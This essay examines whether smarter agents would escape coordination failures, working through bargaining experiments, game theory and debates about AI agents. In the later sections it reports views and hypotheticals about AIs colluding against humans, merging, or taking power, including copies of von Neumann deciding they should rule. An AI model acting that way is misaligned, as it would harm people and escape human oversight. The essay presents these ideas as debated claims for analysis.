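# Whether greater intelligence removes the causes of human coordination failure

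## What coordination failure is and what more intelligence could change

A coordination failure is an outcome that every party likes less than some other outcome they could have reached together. Economists also call it an inefficient outcome. War and an overfished lake are examples, but the plainest case is a sale that falls through even though the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Suppose the owner of a used phone would sell it for anything above $150, and a buyer would pay up to $200. Any price in between would leave both better off than no sale. But the owner holds out for $190, the buyer refuses to go above $165, and the sale falls through.

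Buyers and sellers often fail to make deals that would benefit both. Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, studied 12,012 eBay negotiations over 36 products, in which a buyer and a seller could trade offers until one accepted or quit. The researchers couldn't observe what an item was worth to either side, so they inferred limits on those values from the offers people made, accepted and refused, assuming among other things that people who value an item more tend to offer more. One popular phone sold in 27.6% of its negotiations, but the buyer valued it more than the seller did in at least 50.8% of them. So at least 46% of the sales that would have benefited both sides never happened (1 − 0.276/0.508 = 0.46). For the median product, this lower limit is 37%, and across products it ranges from 18% to 54%.

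Whether smarter hagglers would have closed those deals now matters beyond haggling, because businesses use AI agents to write software and deal with customers, and these agents are starting to deal with each other. Whether very capable AI systems will coordinate well depends on why coordination fails, though some people who write about AI assume that they will.

### Finding a deal, dividing it and trusting it

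Parties can miss a better outcome because they never find it, because they can't agree on how to divide the gains, or because they don't trust each other to keep the agreement. More intelligence would affect each case differently.

Coordination can fail even when the parties want exactly the same thing. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to drive. One learned the American rule of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian rule of pulling to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The failures came from mixing the rules, since either one works if everyone follows it.

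The phone sale goes wrong over how to divide the gain. The prices from $150 to $200 form the bargaining range, meaning the set of divisions that every party prefers to no agreement. Neither side knows both ends of the range, because each side's limit is private information, meaning something relevant that one party knows and the others do not. Asking doesn't help much, because an owner who would take $150 has a good reason to claim that $185 is the lowest possible price, and the buyer knows this. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) described the same difficulty between states, whose leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and can sometimes get better terms by misstating them.

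Now suppose the two do settle on $175, but they live in different cities. Whoever goes first, by sending the money or posting the phone, risks getting nothing in return. With no court or platform to step in, they may sensibly decide not to trade, even though they agree on the price and neither is hiding what the phone is worth to them. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit all parties, but at least one would later gain by breaking it and nothing prevents that.

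Writers use different terms for these cases. The economist Jean-Robert Tyran, in the encyclopedia entry *Coordination Failure*, reserves "coordination failure" for people stuck in a stable but worse arrangement and uses "miscoordination" for people who fail to settle on any arrangement. Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" for failures among agents with the same goals and "conflict" for failures among agents whose goals partly differ. The broad definition, an outcome that everyone likes less than another they could have had, covers all of these cases.

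### Two small games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, describes such situations as games. A game consists of the players, the moves open to each, and each player's payoff in every possible outcome. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player likes that outcome. It can include concern for other people, so the players need not be selfish.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) has a version of the posting problem that uses caps. Bill has a blue cap and prefers a red one, while Rose has a red cap and prefers a blue one. Each must choose between giving their cap to the other and keeping it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1, the other's cap at 2, both caps at 3 and no cap at 0. Bill's payoff comes first in each cell.

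| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Bill gives | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Bill keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping his cap and 2 by giving it. If Rose keeps, Bill gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Whatever Rose does, Bill does better by keeping, and the same is true for Rose. So they both keep and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by giving. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation studied in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story behind the name, in which two prisoners each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call the move that helps the other player "cooperating" (here, giving) and the alternative "defecting" (keeping).

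An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the cap game, the only equilibrium is for both to keep. Both would do better if both gave, but that isn't an equilibrium, because either one could then gain by keeping. Bill can work out his move from his own payoffs alone, and a perfect forecast of Rose's choice would not change it.

Small changes to the payoffs can change the problem completely. Tyran points out that altering two cells turns a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, and the change also works in reverse. If the player who keeps while the other gives got 1 instead of 3, neither would have any reason to keep once they expected the other to give. The result is a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia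 uses these payoffs:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunter hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates. The table has two equilibria, both hunting stag and both hunting hare, and both players prefer the first but may not reach it. A hunter who thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability *q* expects 4*q* from hunting stag and a certain 3 from hunting hare, so stag is the better choice only if *q* is above 3/4. A hunter who has no idea what the partner will do, and so treats the odds as fifty-fifty, should hunt hare. If both think this way, each gets 3, even though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

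Talking helps a lot in this game. With these payoffs, a hunter who intends to go for hare gets 3 whatever the partner does, and so gains nothing by lying about it. Talking helps much less in the cap game, because even after Rose promises to give her cap, she still does better by keeping it.

### Three meanings of "more intelligence"

People who predict that smarter agents will coordinate better can mean several things. One is that smarter agents would make fewer errors with the same information. A seller who takes a low offer as an insult and quits, or who forgets that an unsold phone loses value every month, would do better by thinking more clearly. This helps wherever a mistake caused the failure, but in the cap game the players make no mistake.

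Greater intelligence could also bring better estimates of the world and of other agents. A hunter who can predict the partner well may find that *q* is above 3/4 and go for the stag. A seller who reads buyers well will less often hold out for a price the buyer can't pay. The effect is less clear when both sides improve, since a buyer who reads people better may also be harder to read. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems built from the same underlying model may find it easier to reason about one another, which would be an advantage that two human strangers lack.

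The remaining meaning is the ability to build new institutions or technology. Bill and Rose could send their caps to an escrow service, which forwards them only if both arrive and otherwise returns them. If only one player gives, each now ends up with 1, whereas without escrow the giver would get 0 and the keeper 3. If both give, each gets 2, so giving never leaves a player worse off than keeping. A recent example with AI is *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), in which language-model agents negotiate their own contracts and then carry them out. Jesse Clifton, who researches conflict between AI systems, goes further in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, imagining advanced systems that let their counterparts inspect copies of them, or that jointly build a successor whose goal is to follow their treaty.

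Counting all of this as intelligence would muddle the question of whether intelligence removes coordination failure. Greater intelligence in the strict sense is better reasoning, prediction and planning from given information. An escrow service is a new means of enforcement. Inventing one may take intelligence, but using it takes little, and even very intelligent traders without it still face the payoffs in the original table. Other researchers draw similar distinctions. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) treats understanding others, communication and commitment as separate abilities of an individual, and places institutions at the level of a whole population. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) separates how much agents want to cooperate from whether they have the preconditions for cooperation, such as reputation systems and commitment devices.

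Hammond and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect that coordination failures among AI agents with the same goals will ease as the agents' general capabilities improve. But they think more capability may make things worse when the agents' goals conflict with the desired outcome.

### The ideal-agent test

We can test what better reasoning would fix by imagining that the parties already reason perfectly. Clifton treats rational and intelligent agents as maximising expected utility: they weight how much they like each possible result by how likely it is, then pick the action with the highest total. If such agents still fail to coordinate in some situation, better reasoning alone cannot solve the problem. Something else has to change, such as the payoffs, what the parties can verify about each other, or which promises they can make binding.

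Fearon applied this test to war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so rational leaders should prefer a settlement that gives them the same result without those losses. Fearon argued that many popular explanations of war don't show why leaders fail to reach one. A war may have looked worthwhile to both governments, but that doesn't explain why they fought if a deal would have looked even better.

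Ideal agents clearly fail in the cap game. The stag hunt is less clear, since they might end up at either equilibrium depending on what they expect of each other. Haggling is even harder to judge. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that under certain conditions, private information makes some loss unavoidable.

Decision theorists disagree about what an "ideal" agent would do when another agent's choice is correlated with its own. Suppose Rose is nearly a copy of Bill, and Bill thinks she will make the same choice as he does with probability *r*, whatever he chooses. If he treats his own choice as evidence about hers, giving has an expected payoff of 2*r* and keeping has 3 − 2*r*, so giving is better when *r* is above 3/4. Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning. Causal decision theorists reply that Bill's choice has no effect on Rose's, so he should keep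 his cap whatever she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, both views still have committed defenders. Under both theories, agents whose choices are independent should keep their caps. The dispute is less exotic now that companies can run many copies of the same AI model.

The bigger limit is that the test doesn't show how often real failures are of the kind that ideal agents would share. Fearon wrote that irrationality was doubtless an important cause of war, but that nobody could say how important without first working out the rational case. Even if perfect reasoners could have failed in some negotiation, the actual people may have failed for another reason. The test also doesn't show what would happen with agents who are smarter than people but still far from ideal.

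Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, analysed about 265,000 bargaining sequences between businesses at American used-car auctions. In over half of the failed negotiations, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. Larsen compared the actual results with the best that any bargaining rules could achieve given what each side privately knew. Private information alone accounted for an expected loss of only about $9 to $59, while real bargaining over cars sold by dealers fell short of that best result by a further $377 to $1,123. Most of the loss in this market was therefore avoidable in principle, but a lack of intelligence didn't necessarily cause it. Larsen notes that the traders may have settled into a bad equilibrium, that alternating offers may be a wasteful way to bargain however well people play, or that the theoretically best rules may be too complicated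 to use.

This allows three positions. The first is that limited minds are the main cause of coordination failure, so smarter agents will fail far less. Adele Lopez, answering the 2023 forum question *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, argues that sufficiently intelligent AIs will see that coordination gets them more of what they want and will be clever enough to overcome the obstacles. The second, which draws on Fearon and Clifton, is that the main causes are conflicting interests, private information and unenforceable promises, which can prevent even perfectly rational agents from coordinating. The third is that intelligence matters mainly if it lets agents verify one another and make binding commitments. For example, Wei Dai suggests in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs could merge into a single agent that pursues a combination of their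 goals.

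## The view that limited minds are the main cause

People waste a great deal by failing to agree. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues cite a study of American asbestos lawsuits in which only 37 cents of every dollar the two sides spent reached the plaintiffs. If the parties had settled early, they could have shared much of the rest. People who blame limited minds think smarter parties would have reached those settlements.

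### The argument

Adele Lopez argues that sufficiently intelligent AIs will see that coordination is worthwhile and will be clever enough to overcome the obstacles to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, makes a stronger claim. He imagines twenty AIs, all far smarter than people and with different goals, and expects them to cooperate with each other but not with us.

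Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the effects of AI, argues more generally that people seem to be far worse at coordinating than is possible, so AIs should eventually overtake them at this, as at most other things. The used-car auctions that Larsen studied are consistent with this view, since the traders lost far more than their private information made unavoidable.

This view depends mostly on Lopez's claim that smart agents will overcome the obstacles to coordination. Seeing the benefits of coordination isn't enough, because Bill and Rose in the cap game can already see that they would both do better if they both gave. Lopez suggests that AIs might get further by working out what goes on inside one another, or by using a decision theory that favours cooperation between similar reasoners. But looking inside another agent is a new means of verification, which belongs to the third position.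 Supporting the claim about intelligence itself would require examples of failures that better reasoning alone would fix.

### Bias in bargaining

The best-documented failure of this kind is self-serving bias, the tendency to judge facts and fairness in favour of one's own side. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment in which participants said how much someone should be paid for ten hours of work when another person had been paid $25 for seven. On average, they said $35.24 if they had worked the ten hours themselves and $30.29 if the other person had.

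This kind of bias can prevent a settlement that would benefit both sides. *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo 2014) describes a standard model in which a lawsuit goes to trial if the plaintiff's estimate of the award exceeds the defendant's by at least the sum of their legal costs. Suppose a trial would cost each side $15,000 and both care only about the money they expect to end up with. If both expect an award of $50,000, any settlement between $35,000 and $65,000 is better for both than a trial. But if the plaintiff expects $80,000 and the defendant expects $20,000, the plaintiff will refuse anything below $65,000 and the defendant won't go above $35,000. They go to trial and together lose $30,000 in legal costs.

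More biased bargainers seem to have more trouble agreeing. In a bargaining game where failing to settle led to a costly strike, *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that larger biases strongly predicted longer strikes. That alone doesn't show that bias prolonged the strikes, since stubborn people might be both more biased and slower to settle.

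In the 1995 experiment, which tested the cause directly, Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. The students had 30 minutes to settle, and each lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they never settled, the plaintiff got $30,560, which a real judge had awarded after reading the same papers. The students didn't know the amount. They bargained for real money, at $1 for every $10,000 in the case.

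In a bargaining experiment, some students learned which side of a legal case they were on before reading the testimony. Others learned their side only after reading it and predicting the award. Both groups had the same information when they bargained, but Landeo reports that the students who learned their side first settled less often and took longer. The difference seems to come from how they read the testimony. Autor notes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) that when students learned their side no longer seemed to matter once the researchers controlled for how differently the two sides saw the case.

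The effect may be smaller than this experiment suggested. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated it in a computer laboratory for *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Students who knew their side early again settled less often, but the effect was so much smaller that, in their statistical analysis, a model with no effect received most of the credibility.

If biased thinking stops people from settling, correcting it should help. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock and colleagues used the same case with 49 pairs of business students. Before bargaining, the students in about half the pairs read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed the weaknesses in theirs.

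| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average rounds to settle (failure counted as seven) | 4.08 | 2.39 |

This is good evidence for the limited-minds view, because the payoffs, information and rules were the same in both groups, and only the students' thinking differed. The sample is small, though. Nine pairs failed to settle without the list and one failed with it. The researchers also acknowledge that the students may have guessed what the experiment was meant to show.

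Being smarter may not have the same effect as writing the list. In the researchers' earlier work, simply telling disputants about the bias changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. People expected their opponent to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Spamann (2020) found something similar in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, after randomly assigning 391 students at two leading American law schools to argue one side of a Supreme Court case or to act as a judge. In most of the classes, students had 40 minutes or less with the case. Over half of those who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under a fifth of those who argued against it. Reminding them to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

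These students were presumably well above average at reasoning, but they still had the bias. A specific exercise did help in the 1997 experiment, and an AI agent could do it before every negotiation with almost no effort. It is unclear whether the exercise would work as well for an AI, or whether an AI that argues for one side has the same bias.

Evidence from real negotiations is weaker. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that linked self-serving views of fairness to failed negotiations. Autor warns that the negotiators may have stated their views strategically, and something else may have caused both the bias and the failures.

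### Trades across several issues

People can also miss a deal because they treat each issue separately. Suppose a bakery and a gym share a building, and they have to divide the parking spaces and the hours at the loading dock. Each gives 100 points to getting everything it wants:

| | All the dock hours | All the parking |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 80 | 20 |
| Gym | 20 | 80 |

If the bakery takes all the dock hours and the gym takes all the parking, each business gets 80 points. Splitting each issue evenly looks fair but gives each business only 40 + 10 = 50 points.

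With two issues, this trade is easy to spot once both sides say what they care about, but it gets much harder to spot as the number of issues grows. A contract with 20 clauses and two options for each has more than a million possible versions (2²⁰), and no human negotiator will compare them all. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* suggests that AI tools could help by simulating thousands of hours of negotiation and testing a vast number of possible agreements before proposing one.

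But finding the better deals doesn't settle who gets the gains. Suppose the gym learns that the bakery cares little about parking. It could demand all the parking and a quarter of the dock hours, which would give the gym 85 points and the bakery 60. Both would still do better than with the even split. The bakery therefore has a reason to hide how little it wants the parking. If both businesses hide their preferences, they may never find the trade, because a faster search helps only if the agents doing it know what each side wants.

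### Disagreement about facts

Many disputes involve people who believe different things about the world, and Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem gives a mathematical reason to think that ideal reasoners would have fewer of them. The theorem applies to two people who start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either gets any private evidence, and who update it correctly by the rules of probability. Their current estimates of how likely some event is must also be common knowledge, meaning that each knows both estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Under these conditions, the two estimates must be equal, even if the two people never share the evidence behind them.

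In the proof, the two people are Ann and Bob, and *C* is everything that is common knowledge between them. If it is common knowledge that Ann's estimate is *a*, then her estimate would be *a* given any private evidence consistent with *C*. Averaging over those possibilities gives the event a probability of *a* given *C*. If Bob's estimate, *b*, is also common knowledge, the same reasoning gives a probability of *b*. Since Ann and Bob share a prior, the event has only one probability given *C*, so *a* = *b*.

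The lawsuit with $15,000 in legal costs on each side shows how this could help. Suppose the plaintiff will get either $100,000 or nothing, and both sides initially think these are equally likely. Each privately consults an expert who is right 80% of the time, and the experts' errors are independent. Each expert predicts that their own client will win. The plaintiff now puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 80% and the defendant puts it at 20%, so they expect awards of $80,000 and $20,000 and can't settle. If they honestly share these estimates, each can work out what the other's expert said. The two opinions cancel out and both sides return to 50%, which makes any settlement between $35,000 and $65,000 better for both than a trial.

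This argument depends on both sides reporting their estimates honestly. The plaintiff wants the defendant to expect a large award, and so has a reason to say 80% whatever the expert said. A clever defendant knows this and ignores the number. Aumann's theorem applies when each side knows the other's real estimate, which may differ from what the other side claims. The theorem also assumes a shared prior, which is a strong assumption because people and AI systems can start out with different views about which evidence to trust.

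The students in the motorcycle case were in a simpler position than Aumann's reasoners, because both sides had read the same papers. With a shared prior and correct reasoning, they would have made the same prediction without communicating. The gap of more than $20,000 suggests that better reasoning could resolve at least some disagreements. It can't fix failures like the one in the cap game, which don't come from disagreement about facts.

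### Cheap negotiation by AI

Some deals fail because arranging them would cost more than the parties would gain. Transaction costs are the costs of finding a partner, negotiating, and writing and enforcing a contract. Suppose a photograph is worth $5 to an AI company as training data, and the photographer would license it for $1. Both could gain, but not if agreeing on the licence takes $50 worth of somebody's time. If two AI agents could negotiate the licence for ten cents, the deal would go through.

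Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, suggest that AI agents could negotiate access, credit and payment for individual creators on a scale that people couldn't manage. They count about 280 licensing deals between copyright holders and AI companies as of April 2026, but the ones they describe mostly involve large firms such as News Corp and Warner. They also expect the agents to create new problems, including miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and want legal and technical supervision to deal with them.

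Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how AI negotiation might work. People would tell their own AI delegates openly what they want. The delegates would then talk through a neutral AI mediator, which could hear each side's private information without passing it on and would look for deals that both sides would like. Forethought also imagines AI matchmakers that find people who could benefit from working together, and AI arbitrators that settle disputes cheaply, so that fear of an expensive dispute no longer deters people from making deals.

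In the phone sale, a mediator that knew the seller would take $150 and the buyer would pay $200 could propose $175. But suppose the mediator always splits the difference between the limits they state, and the seller claims to need at least $180. The price rises to $190, so the seller makes an extra $15 by lying. If the buyer also lies and claims a limit of $170, the mediator sees no possible deal and the sale falls through, as it did when they haggled in person.

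Forethought acknowledges this problem, noting that impossibility theorems imply people will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator unless the system gives up many good deals. It hopes designers can make lying rarely worthwhile, or make it hard to tell when lying would help. It also thinks that systems secure enough for high-stakes negotiations don't exist yet, and that nobody has worked out how to make a delegate serve a person's real interests rather than tell them what they want to hear.

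Some of these savings depend on more than thinking. AI can make mental work such as reading contracts and comparing offers cheaper, but an arbitrator's ruling is useful only if a court will enforce it or the contract carries it out automatically.

### The historical argument and Hanson's doubt

Kokotajlo also sees a long historical trend towards better coordination and expects AI to continue it. A tiger that attacked one hunter-gatherer could face the whole band. Raiders who plundered a farming village could later face an army of thousands, with professional soldiers, that many villages had worked together for years to raise. European empires divided much of the world between them even while fighting each other.

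An obvious objection is that these societies still fought one another. One reader pointed out that each group could unite against weaker outsiders but couldn't keep the peace with its equals, and suggested that more capable groups may face harder coordination problems because their world is larger and more complicated. Kokotajlo can accept much of this. The Spanish conquistadors fought among themselves and still conquered much of the Americas, which Kokotajlo takes to show that AIs could take power from people without coordinating especially well. Such a takeover would be a serious danger, but it wouldn't show that intelligence removes coordination failure.

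The history also doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence. Humans are smarter than tigers, but nineteenth-century Europeans had much the same brains as hunter-gatherers. They also had writing, states, money and professional armies. Most of the trend therefore seems to come from institutions and technology, although smarter agents might develop these faster.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AIs would naturally join forces. He reads Yudkowsky as saying that AIs would merge into a single system, and finds this implausible. Kokotajlo expects AIs to gang up on people as people ganged up on horses. Hanson replies that horses are terrible at coordinating compared with people, that they didn't build humans, and that humans didn't start out working for individual horses in a society run by horses. He says AIs will start out working for many different people and organisations, and he sees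 no good reason to expect them to form a coalition against everyone else. Kokotajlo answers that people are also terrible at coordinating compared with AIs, and that having built the AIs helps people only if people manage to align them or limit what they can do.

Hanson has also argued that agents with exactly the same values can still coordinate poorly, as the two driving models did when they had learned different rules for emergency vehicles. Agency problems, by contrast, arise when someone relies on an agent whose interests differ from their own. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that research on these problems hasn't found that they get worse when the agent is smarter.

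In the discussion after Paulson's question, one participant imagined that billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, all doing tasks for people, decide that they themselves should be in charge. Another doubted that the copies would decide anything as a group, because cooperating even with a near-copy of yourself isn't trivial. This participant expected most of them to end up working for whichever people had created them or worked most closely with them. Von Neumann helped found game theory, so if his copies failed to cooperate, a lack of insight into the problem would be an unlikely cause.

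### What the view has to show

Smarter agents will fail far less only if better thinking would fix the failures that cause most of the loss. In one article, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours comes close to claiming that it would. It thinks most harmful decisions happen because people misunderstand a situation, don't foresee the consequences or fail to find a less harmful solution. But in a note, it cites Fearon's argument that leaders often choose war over a less harmful solution because they have trouble sharing information or making reliable commitments. Better thinking doesn't obviously remove either difficulty.

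Even people who expect AIs to coordinate well disagree about whether limited minds are the main cause. Wei Dai, who thinks AIs will coordinate much more easily than people, blames much of the waste in large companies on people's inability to enforce agreements. Employees shirk, managers build empires and departments fight each other, even though they might all be better off if everyone agreed to stop. Defenders of the limited-minds view would have to show that smarter employees would stop without any new way to check on each other or any new penalty for breaking the agreement.

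## The view that incentives are the cause, and the case of conflicting interests

People who hold the second position doubt that smarter employees would stop shirking, because each would still gain by it. They think most coordination failures also come from people's incentives.

Clifton defends a version of this view for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), a series written with Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, Clifton argues that even extremely capable AGIs may sometimes end up in conflicts that all of them would have preferred to avoid. This claim is modest, because one realistic way for ideal agents to fail would be enough to establish it. But anyone who thinks incentives are the main cause of coordination failure also has to show that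 such failures are common.

### How rational agents can fail

Clifton lists the ways that agents who maximise expected utility can reach an inefficient outcome. One is that they have private information they can't or won't disclose. For example, a country may attack because it thinks its rival will probably give in, and then find itself in a long war. Another is that they can't commit, as in the cap game.

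Some stakes are also hard to divide. Two countries that claim the same holy site can't each take half of it and be satisfied. They could draw lots, which would give each an even chance of getting the site without a war, but they may have no way to make the loser accept the result.

Even when a good equilibrium exists, agents may settle on a worse one, like two hunters who both go for hare. Clifton thinks this is unlikely among rational agents but can't rule it out. Agents may also miscoordinate, meaning each acts sensibly given its own forecast but the forecasts are wrong. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and each can swerve. Suppose swerving is worth 0, going straight while the other swerves is worth 1, and a crash is worth −10. A driver should go straight if the chance that the other will swerve is above 10/11. If both drivers put that chance at 95%, both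 go straight and they crash.

Clifton argues informally that this list is complete, apart from a few implausible cases. The argument starts from a 2010 result by Kalai and colleagues about agents who have no private information, can make binding promises that depend on each other's promises, and can use a shared lottery. Such agents can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself. So if every equilibrium is inefficient, the agents must lack the promises or the lottery, or have private information. In all other games an efficient equilibrium exists, and agents who miss it have either settled on an inefficient one or failed to reach an equilibrium.

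The last step is hard to dispute, because it only sorts the remaining cases into two groups. The first step is less secure. Kalai and colleagues proved their theorem for two players, so the argument depends on a similar result for larger groups. The causes also overlap. If two countries could draw lots for the holy site but the loser would fight anyway, their problem is an inability to commit. If they can't draw lots, there may be no outcome that both prefer to war, so the war wouldn't be inefficient by Clifton's definition.

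### A game that understanding doesn't fix

Conflicting interests do the most obvious damage when people share the benefits of something but pay for it separately. Economists call something a public good if everybody can benefit from it and nobody can be excluded, as with a sea wall that protects a whole village.

The economist Akira Okada uses an example in *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (2018) in which four players have $10 each and decide how much to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four. If everyone contributes $10, the pot grows from $40 to $64 and each player gets $16. If nobody contributes, each keeps $10. If three contribute $10 and one contributes nothing, the pot grows from $30 to $48 and each player gets $12. The free-rider also keeps the original $10, ending up with $22.

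| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4 | $10 |
| 1 | $8 | $14 |
| 2 | $12 | $18 |
| 3 | $16 | $22 |

In every row, keeping the money pays $6 more than contributing it, because a $10 contribution adds $16 to the final pot but returns only $4 to the contributor. If all four players keep their money, they miss out on $24 in total. But as in the cap game, neither seeing this nor predicting the others perfectly changes anyone's best choice.

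People contribute more than this reasoning predicts, partly because some misunderstand the game. According to *Cooperation in the Age of COVID-19* (2020), an experiment by Andreoni found that 75% of participants cooperated on average, about half out of kindness and half out of confusion about the payoffs. Smarter players would presumably be less confused, so if nothing else about them changed, they would contribute less.

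Kindness has a different effect, because the dollar amounts in the table leave out part of what matters to a kind person. In an experiment described in the same paper, about 30% of participants were pure free-riders, while the others were willing to contribute to some extent, especially if other people did too. These conditional contributors may be in something like a stag hunt, where a better forecast of what the others will do can lead to cooperation. Greater intelligence could therefore help a group of them cooperate, but it wouldn't turn a free-rider into a conditional contributor.

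### Playing again

Players who will meet again can punish a free-rider by refusing to contribute in later rounds. Suppose that after each round the same four players play another with probability *δ*, called the continuation probability. Each player contributes until somebody fails to, after which nobody contributes again.

Let *T* (for temptation) be the payoff from keeping while the others contribute, *R* the payoff when everyone contributes, and *P* the payoff when nobody does. In this game *T* is $22, *R* is $16 and *P* is $10. A player who always contributes gets *R* in every round, which has an expected total of

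*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *δ*).

A player who keeps the money now gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, for an expected total of *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Contributing is at least as good if

*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

Here the right-hand side is (22 − 16)/(22 − 10), or 1/2. A free-rider gains $6 now and loses $6 in each later round. When *δ* is 1/2, players expect one more round on average, so the expected loss equals the gain. The threshold is also 1/2 in the cap game, where *T*, *R* and *P* are 3, 2 and 1. The threat is believable because once everyone expects the others to keep their money, keeping is the best response.

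This remedy works only if the players don't know when the game will end. If they know that the tenth round is the last, they have nothing to lose by keeping their money then. Nothing they do in the ninth round can therefore affect the tenth, so they should keep their money in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who don't think that far ahead might cooperate for most of the game, and so do better than perfect reasoners.

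The players also have to find out whether somebody has cheated. If they learn what happened in each round only after playing the next one, a free-rider can collect $22 twice before the punishment starts. The condition then becomes *δ*² ≥ 1/2, which raises the threshold to about 0.71. If they never find out, no continuation probability is high enough. Knowing who cheated matters too. If the pot holds $30, the players can tell that someone probably kept $10 but not who did, so the others can only respond by punishing everyone, including themselves.

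Greater intelligence could still help in a repeated game. Smarter players might be better at detecting cheating from incomplete evidence. They might also be better at settling on cooperation, since never contributing remains an equilibrium however long the game lasts. This could partly explain why more intelligent people have cooperated more in some laboratory experiments with repeated games. But intelligence doesn't ensure that players will meet the same partners again or be able to see what those partners did.

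### Signing a contract

One reply is that rational players would sign a contract instead of relying on threats. This idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people can often resolve the harm they do each other by bargaining. George Stigler later named the argument the Coase theorem. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives a modern version, in which voluntary bargaining leads to an efficient outcome if property rights are clear and perfectly enforced, everyone has complete information and negotiation costs nothing.

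Okada illustrates the theorem with a steel mill whose smoke harms a laundry. At full output, the mill earns $1,000 and the laundry earns nothing. At half output, the mill earns $750 and the laundry earns $500. The mill has the right to produce as much as it likes, so without a deal it runs at full output. But halving output would cost the mill $250 and earn the laundry $500. If the laundry pays the mill $375 to do it, both end up $125 better off.

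Ellingsen and Paltseva note that nobody has proved the Coase theorem in full generality, although most economists accept it. Medema (2020) points out that some economists believe versions of it that others consider demonstrably false.

A contract seems to solve the $10 game easily. It would require each of the four players to contribute $10, but only if all four sign. Anyone who refuses gets $10 instead of $16, so everyone should sign.

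If one player doesn't turn up, the other three could either give up and take $10 each or make a new contract among themselves and get $12 each. Rational players would take the $12. The fourth player can predict this, and so stays away and collects $22.

Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does voluntary participation undermine the Coase Theorem?*, modeled this problem. They argued that if agreements are really voluntary, people must be free to stay out of the bargaining. Their model therefore has two stages. Everyone first decides separately whether to participate, and then the participants bargain freely and reach the best deal for themselves as a group. The deal concerns whether to provide an all-or-nothing public good, such as a bridge.

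Dixit and Olson found outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient. Free-riding isn't necessarily wasteful in their model, because one bridge is enough for everyone and the total net benefit is the same whoever pays for it. But even very small transaction costs can upset the efficient equilibrium. They concluded that economists shouldn't assume free bargaining always leads to efficiency.

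The $10 game shows how much a group can lose this way. A contract between two players would leave each with only $8, so a contract is worthwhile only if at least three participate. In one equilibrium, three players participate and one doesn't. The three stay in because the contract would collapse if any of them left, and the fourth stays out because joining would reduce their payoff from $22 to $16. The four players get $58 in total, out of a possible $64. In another equilibrium, nobody participates, since one person can't make a contract alone, and the group gets $40 in total.

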